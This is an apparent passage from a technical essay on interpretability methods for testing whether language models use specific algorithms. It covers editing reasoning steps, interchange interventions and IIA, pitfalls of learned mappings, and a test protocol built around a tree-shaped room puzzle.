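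Results with newer models depend on the puzzle. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and also reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi drops sharply as local errors compound. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that frontier models still failed on deep problems without tools, and that letting them write and run code largely prevented this. But GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, so a failure after 40 or 100 moves is not a general limit on written plans.

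A better test would separate choosing a move from keeping track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) does this by supplying the optimal strategy and requiring the model to write the new state after every move. A model that picks the right disk but records the wrong position has followed the algorithm and made an error in execution, whereas one that picks the wrong disk from a correct position has departed from the algorithm.

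### Editing a step

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses its written steps is to change one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) states that if a model depends on its intermediate steps, changing one that matters should change the output predictably. A drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence, because almost any damage to a trace can cause one. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore constructs edits that have a known target answer and checks whether the model switches to it.

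Suppose that, in the six-city problem, a model has written the lengths of two routes, 195 for 0-5-4-1-3-2-0 and 201 for 0-4-5-1-3-2-0, and is about to choose between them. An experimenter changes 195 to 205 and lets the model continue. If the model compares the written totals, it should now choose the second route. A random answer or a refusal would show only that the edit had disturbed the model.

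The experiment also needs a harmless edit as a control. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) changes one intermediate value in a problem, has a program recompute everything that follows, and counts how often the model gives the new answer. In a placebo condition, the edit preserves the problem's meaning, so the answer should not change. The study includes problems the model originally got wrong, because testing only those it got right could misrepresent how it usually reasons.

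*Breaking the Chain* (2026) also corrects a model's faulty intermediate results, such as wrong scores on a marking rubric, and checks whether the final decision improves to match. This helps distinguish a model that uses its intermediate results from one that is merely easy to mislead.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If the model still chooses the first route after the edit, it may have ignored the edited total, or it may have added up the distances again and found the mistake. The new sum is visible if the model writes it out, but the model could also compute it in its activations. Editing the distances in the prompt to match the new total would remove the conflict, but the model could then get the new answer from the prompt without using its reasoning text.

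Editing a written search can test the model's next steps as well as its final answer. In an A* trace, raising a cell's g from 5 to 9 should make the search explore a different cell first if one now has a lower f. A similar edit could test the breadth-first steps that Lippl and colleagues found in Phi-4's traces. If the model has written a list of rooms still to visit, an experimenter could move the last room to the front. If the model uses the list as a breadth-first queue, it should explore that room next and then add its exits to the end of the list.

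## What it takes to show that a model uses an algorithm

When a model writes its queue of rooms into the text, a researcher can see what to edit. Activations aren't labeled, so the researcher first has to guess which part of the network holds each intermediate result before testing whether a forward pass follows an algorithm. A wrong guess can still produce convincing data.

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2020, is a formal framework for such tests. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, states that an algorithm is an abstraction of a model if every change to one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as the matching change to the model's activations.

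### Swapping a variable

Suppose that a model solves the seven-room tree by finding the room that leads to the goal. Call this variable V. It is 45 if the goal is 167 or 91, and 90 if the goal is 49 or 9. A researcher who thinks that a certain vector holds V can test this in three steps:

1. Patch the vector from a run with a source goal, such as 49, into a run with a base goal, such as 91.
2. Make the same change in the algorithm. The goal is still 91, but V is now 90, so the first move should be 90.
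3. Check whether the model's first move is also 90.

This is an interchange intervention, which amounts to activation patching with a prediction attached. Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps that turn out as predicted:

IIA = swaps in which the model's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps

Each of the four goals can be the base or the source, which gives 16 pairs. If 14 of them match, IIA is 87.5%. This score overstates the evidence, because in eight of the pairs V is the same in both runs, so the algorithm predicts no change. A vector that plays no part in the task would match on those eight and score 50%. The other eight pairs test the claim, and the model matches on six of them, or 75%.

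A model can get every answer right and still fail some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs but has an IIA of 81.25%, because six swaps gave the wrong output. An average can also hide whether failures are concentrated on particular inputs. If both failures in the room example had 9 as the source goal, the account would fail for that goal but hold for the other three. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore groups inputs by whether they can be swapped for one another, and trains a classifier to predict where an account holds.

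A variable may be spread across neurons that also represent other things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activation space, describing the same vectors with different axes. Its method, distributed alignment search, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the rotation so that swapping values along the chosen axes makes the model's output match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the approach to Alpaca, a language model.

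### When the mapping does the work

Because training optimises the mapping, a high IIA may reflect what the mapping computes rather than what the network computes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the extreme case, where the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, including that no layer loses information about the input. A complex enough mapping can then compute from an activation what the algorithm would do, and produce a new activation that makes the network do it.

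In their experiments, language models had to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. IIA reached 100% with a sufficiently complex mapping, even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear mapping, it came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which assumes that models store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that clearly don't, but reports no known example in a pretrained large language model. Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA was low when they tested their mapping on names that were not in its training data. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that a mapping learned from limited data will work on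 new inputs.

Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two-digit addition in Llama-3.1 8B. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to locate a carry variable in the model. Using a slightly more flexible linear mapping, which can also stretch and skew two dimensions, the researchers found one that passed this test. But when they removed those two dimensions from the activations, the model's accuracy only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components may have compensated, but the model probably doesn't use these dimensions to add.

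The mapping had joined two unrelated directions. Activations along one differ between sums with and without a carry, and pushing along the other raises or lowers the answer. With the same method, the researchers could make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10. They also found a "rule" in Pythia-1B that gives a female subject a plural verb, as in "the woman are". This is a good control because no competent model of English follows such a rule. If a method can confirm a rule that the model surely lacks, its confirmation of a plausible rule is weak evidence that the model uses it.

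### Waking an idle pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had shown a related problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third number carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is zero for every input. If we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, although the patch didn't change the third number. The patch used the difference in the first number between the two runs to make the second number nonzero, which changed the output.

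Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. Patching along one direction in a feed-forward block reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by 46.7%, while patching the whole block slightly widened it. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its reduction falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

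Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the patches in feed-forward blocks changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. In Alpaca, they had seen an IIA of around 85%. They also show that the check can reject a genuine pathway. The third number in the toy network carries the input, but applying the check to it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

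The check is therefore not decisive. But Makelov and colleagues have a fair answer on the 4.2%. Several components often contribute to one signal, so a part that closes half the gap matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The comparison with the whole block is harder to dismiss. If patching part of a component has a large effect but patching all of it has none, researchers need to explain why before treating that part as a variable the model uses.

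In the toy network, the patched state (3, 2, 1) never occurs naturally, because the second number is always zero without patching. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, also produce unnatural activations. These are harmful if they trigger a pathway that the model would not otherwise use, but not if the difference has no effect on later layers. Penalizing unnatural activations while training the mapping reduced the problem in a model with 7 billion weights, without lowering accuracy.

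### More than one correct explanation

Even a sound method may confirm several incompatible accounts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for an exhaustive search, which found:

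- 85 parts of the network that each compute XOR perfectly alone
- an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates
- 159 mappings with an IIA of 100% for just two candidate algorithms, with some for each.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't narrow the options to one, because many are about equally simple. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't use the experiment to predict how many explanations to expect for them.

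One response is that it doesn't matter if several explanations fit, as long as an explanation predicts and controls behaviour. XOR is an unusually bad test of this response, because it has only four inputs and every candidate explanation gets all of them right. Rival explanations of how a model solves a room puzzle, however, will make different predictions on some deeper tree.

Large models can also contain several working routes to one answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They processed the name through only some of the layers and filled the skipped layers with activations for another person, such as Bill Gates. They looked for sets of layers that were enough to produce "German" but would fail if any one layer were left out. They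 found a second such set for 80.1% of facts in Llama-3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3-8B. In Llama, the main route was complete by about layer 5 on average, and the alternative by about layer 14.

A layer can therefore be essential to one route even though the model can reach the answer without it. It is unclear whether the models normally use the alternative routes or use them only because of the intervention.

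*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also running every analysis on a network with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics indicated that a dead salmon was responding to photographs of people. The random-weight control would have revealed that untrained language models can reach perfect IIA. But distinguishing between two routes that both exist in a trained model takes more targeted interventions.

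### What behaviour can rule out

Tests on larger problems need no mapping. One way to grade their difficulty is to use algebraic circuits, which break an expression into additions and multiplications. A circuit's size is its number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven operations, but the depth is seven when adding them one at a time and three when adding them in pairs. A program can generate any number of new expressions of a chosen size and depth, and mixing additions with multiplications limits how far a model can regroup the operations.

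Varying size and depth separately helps explain why a model fails. A model that fails only as depth grows may have too few layers, while one that fails as size grows at constant depth may be losing track of items. But success at greater depth rules out only the shortcuts that would have failed there. A model can also follow the right procedure and still fail because errors accumulate, as the Tower of Hanoi results showed.

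Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, propose a five-level scale for understanding an algorithm. Their questions on Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor include:

| Level | Task |
|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show every step for 462 and 948 |
| 3. Representation | Write a program that works for any two integers |
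| 4. Example or explanation | Find the number below 55 that needs the most steps when paired with 55 |
| 5. Changes to the problem | If x is larger than y, does doubling x always require more divisions? |

The answer at level 4 is 34. At level 5 the answer is no, since 3 and 2 need two divisions but 6 and 2 need only one. Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could pass the first three levels. The higher levels test whether a model can reason about a method, not whether it uses the method. A model might explain breadth-first search perfectly and still choose room 45 some other way. Reid and Vempala's definition allows for this, because the procedure someone runs internally may differ from the one they understand.

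A feature of a model can also predict its behaviour without producing it. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found across five tasks that features that cause a model's answers predicted its success on unfamiliar inputs better than other features did. But *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found attention patterns that predicted how models would generalise, even though causal tests suggested that the patterns suppressed the predicted behaviour. Accurate prediction is therefore good evidence that an account has captured something real, but interventions are still needed to test what causes the behaviour.

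### A protocol for the room puzzle

The seven-room tree is too small for a good swap. V has the same value as the first move, so a vector that seems to hold V may simply hold the answer. Adding a level separates them:

```
                  114
             /           \
           45             90
         /    \         /    \
      167      91     49      9
      / \      / \    / \     / \
    23  140  78  12 150 31  66  105
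```

If the goal is 12, the path is 114, 45, 91, 12. The room that leads to the goal is now 91, and the first move is 45.

Before looking at any activations, the researcher writes each candidate as a program with a fixed number of steps and records what it predicts. The next table shows this for six candidates, with exits in the order shown. The last column gives the effect of changing 91 to 49 when the procedure is working with 91.

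| Procedure | Errors as the tree grows | Order in which rooms become active | Effect of changing 91 to 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Increase with depth and with branching | 114, then 45 and 90, then 167, 91, 49 and 9, then the bottom row | 91 drops out of the queue, so the search misses 12 |
| Depth-first search | Increase with both, mainly for goals in branches it tries late | 114, 45, 167, 23, 140, 91, 78, 12 | The search explores 150 and 31 instead of 78 and 12 |
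| Backward chaining | Begin at a fixed depth, whatever the branching | 12, 91, 45, 114 | The first move becomes 90 |
| Path merging | Begin at a fixed depth, which doubles with each extra layer | Many rooms at once, including rooms off the path | The first move becomes 90, if the swap comes before the merge that needs it |
| Local heuristic: take the exit whose number is closest to the goal's | About half wrong with two exits and two thirds with three, at any depth beyond one | Only 45 and 90 | None |
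| One-step shortcut: write the room that leads to the goal | None at depth two, all wrong beyond it | 12, 91 | The model writes 49, which is not an exit of 114 |

The behavioural tests come first because they are easy to run. In a tree six levels deep, giving every room a third exit raises the number of rooms from 127 to 1,093. A forward search that visits one room at a time then has up to 8.6 times as many rooms to visit, but backward chaining still visits seven. Making the tree deeper distinguishes backward chaining from path merging. Going from three levels to six adds three lookups to backward chaining but only one layer to an ideal path merge.

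These predictions depend on how the algorithm is implemented and how long the list of connections is. A breadth-first search that handles a whole level in parallel would be much less sensitive to branching, and a longer list makes every lookup harder. The model's wrong answers are therefore worth recording too. Backward chaining that stops too early would answer 91, a room on the correct path but too far down, while the local heuristic would choose a wrong exit.

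Next, probes can test the order of activation given in the table. If a probe never finds 45 after 91, that would count against backward chaining. Finding 90 in the activations doesn't refute it, because 90 is in the prompt.

For the swap, the source prompt should have different connections, in which 49 leads to the goal but lies below 45, so that the correct first move is 45 in both prompts. If the patched model answers 90, it can't have copied that answer from either run, so it must have used the patched 49 together with the base prompt's connections, where 90 leads to 49. The local heuristic also answers 45 before the swap, because 12 is closer to 45 than to 90, but the swap shouldn't change its answer.

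A forward search could also produce this result, because it has to remember how it reached each room, and changing that record from 91 to 49 could lead back to 90. The order of activation can help distinguish forward search from backward chaining. To distinguish backward chaining from path merging, the experimenter can use a longer path and replace what a room's token holds about rooms two or more levels above it. Path merging needs this information, but backward chaining does not, because it looks up one room at a time.

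The researcher should fit any mapping on one set of trees and measure IIA on other trees with new room numbers and greater depths. Only pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change should count. Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the score the mapping can produce on its own.

### Testing a claim of composition

AlgEval's working method involves locating an operation and ablating it. Showing that the model builds backward chaining by repeating the operation "find the room that leads to this one" requires four more tests.

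An operation is necessary if the model fails without it. Suppose different attention heads carry out the first and second lookups. Disabling only the heads for the second lookup should make the model fail on the fifteen-room puzzle, which needs both lookups, but not on the seven-room puzzle, where one lookup gives the first move. If nothing changes, other parts of the model may have compensated, so the researcher has to check for that before concluding that the heads don't matter.

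To test whether the proposed components are sufficient, the researcher keeps their activations and replaces those in the rest of the network with activations from unrelated trees. The model should still find the path on the trees it solved before. On the trees it failed, it should name the same wrong rooms, because a composition that explains only the successes leaves out part of the procedure.

Showing that an intervention has a specific effect requires controls that disturb the model equally but should not have the same effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared patches at two neighbouring tokens in Gemma 3. Patching the first recovered 24.3% of the effect on the model's expressed confidence, while patching the next recovered −1.4%, even though both patches moved the activations a similarly small distance from their natural values. On the tree, changing the first lookup's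 result should change what the model looks up next but not its ability to read the start or the goal. Random vectors of the same length would serve as another control, which AlgoTrace lacked for its travelling salesperson results.

Transfer means that the same components do the same job in other tasks. Heads that find the room leading to 12 should also find someone's mother in a family tree. A stricter test combines familiar steps in a new way, such as finding the room two levels above 12 and then naming its lowest-numbered exit. The two lookups lead to room 45, whose lowest exit is 91. If the experimenter replaces 45 with 90 after the second lookup, the model should answer 9, the lowest exit from 90.
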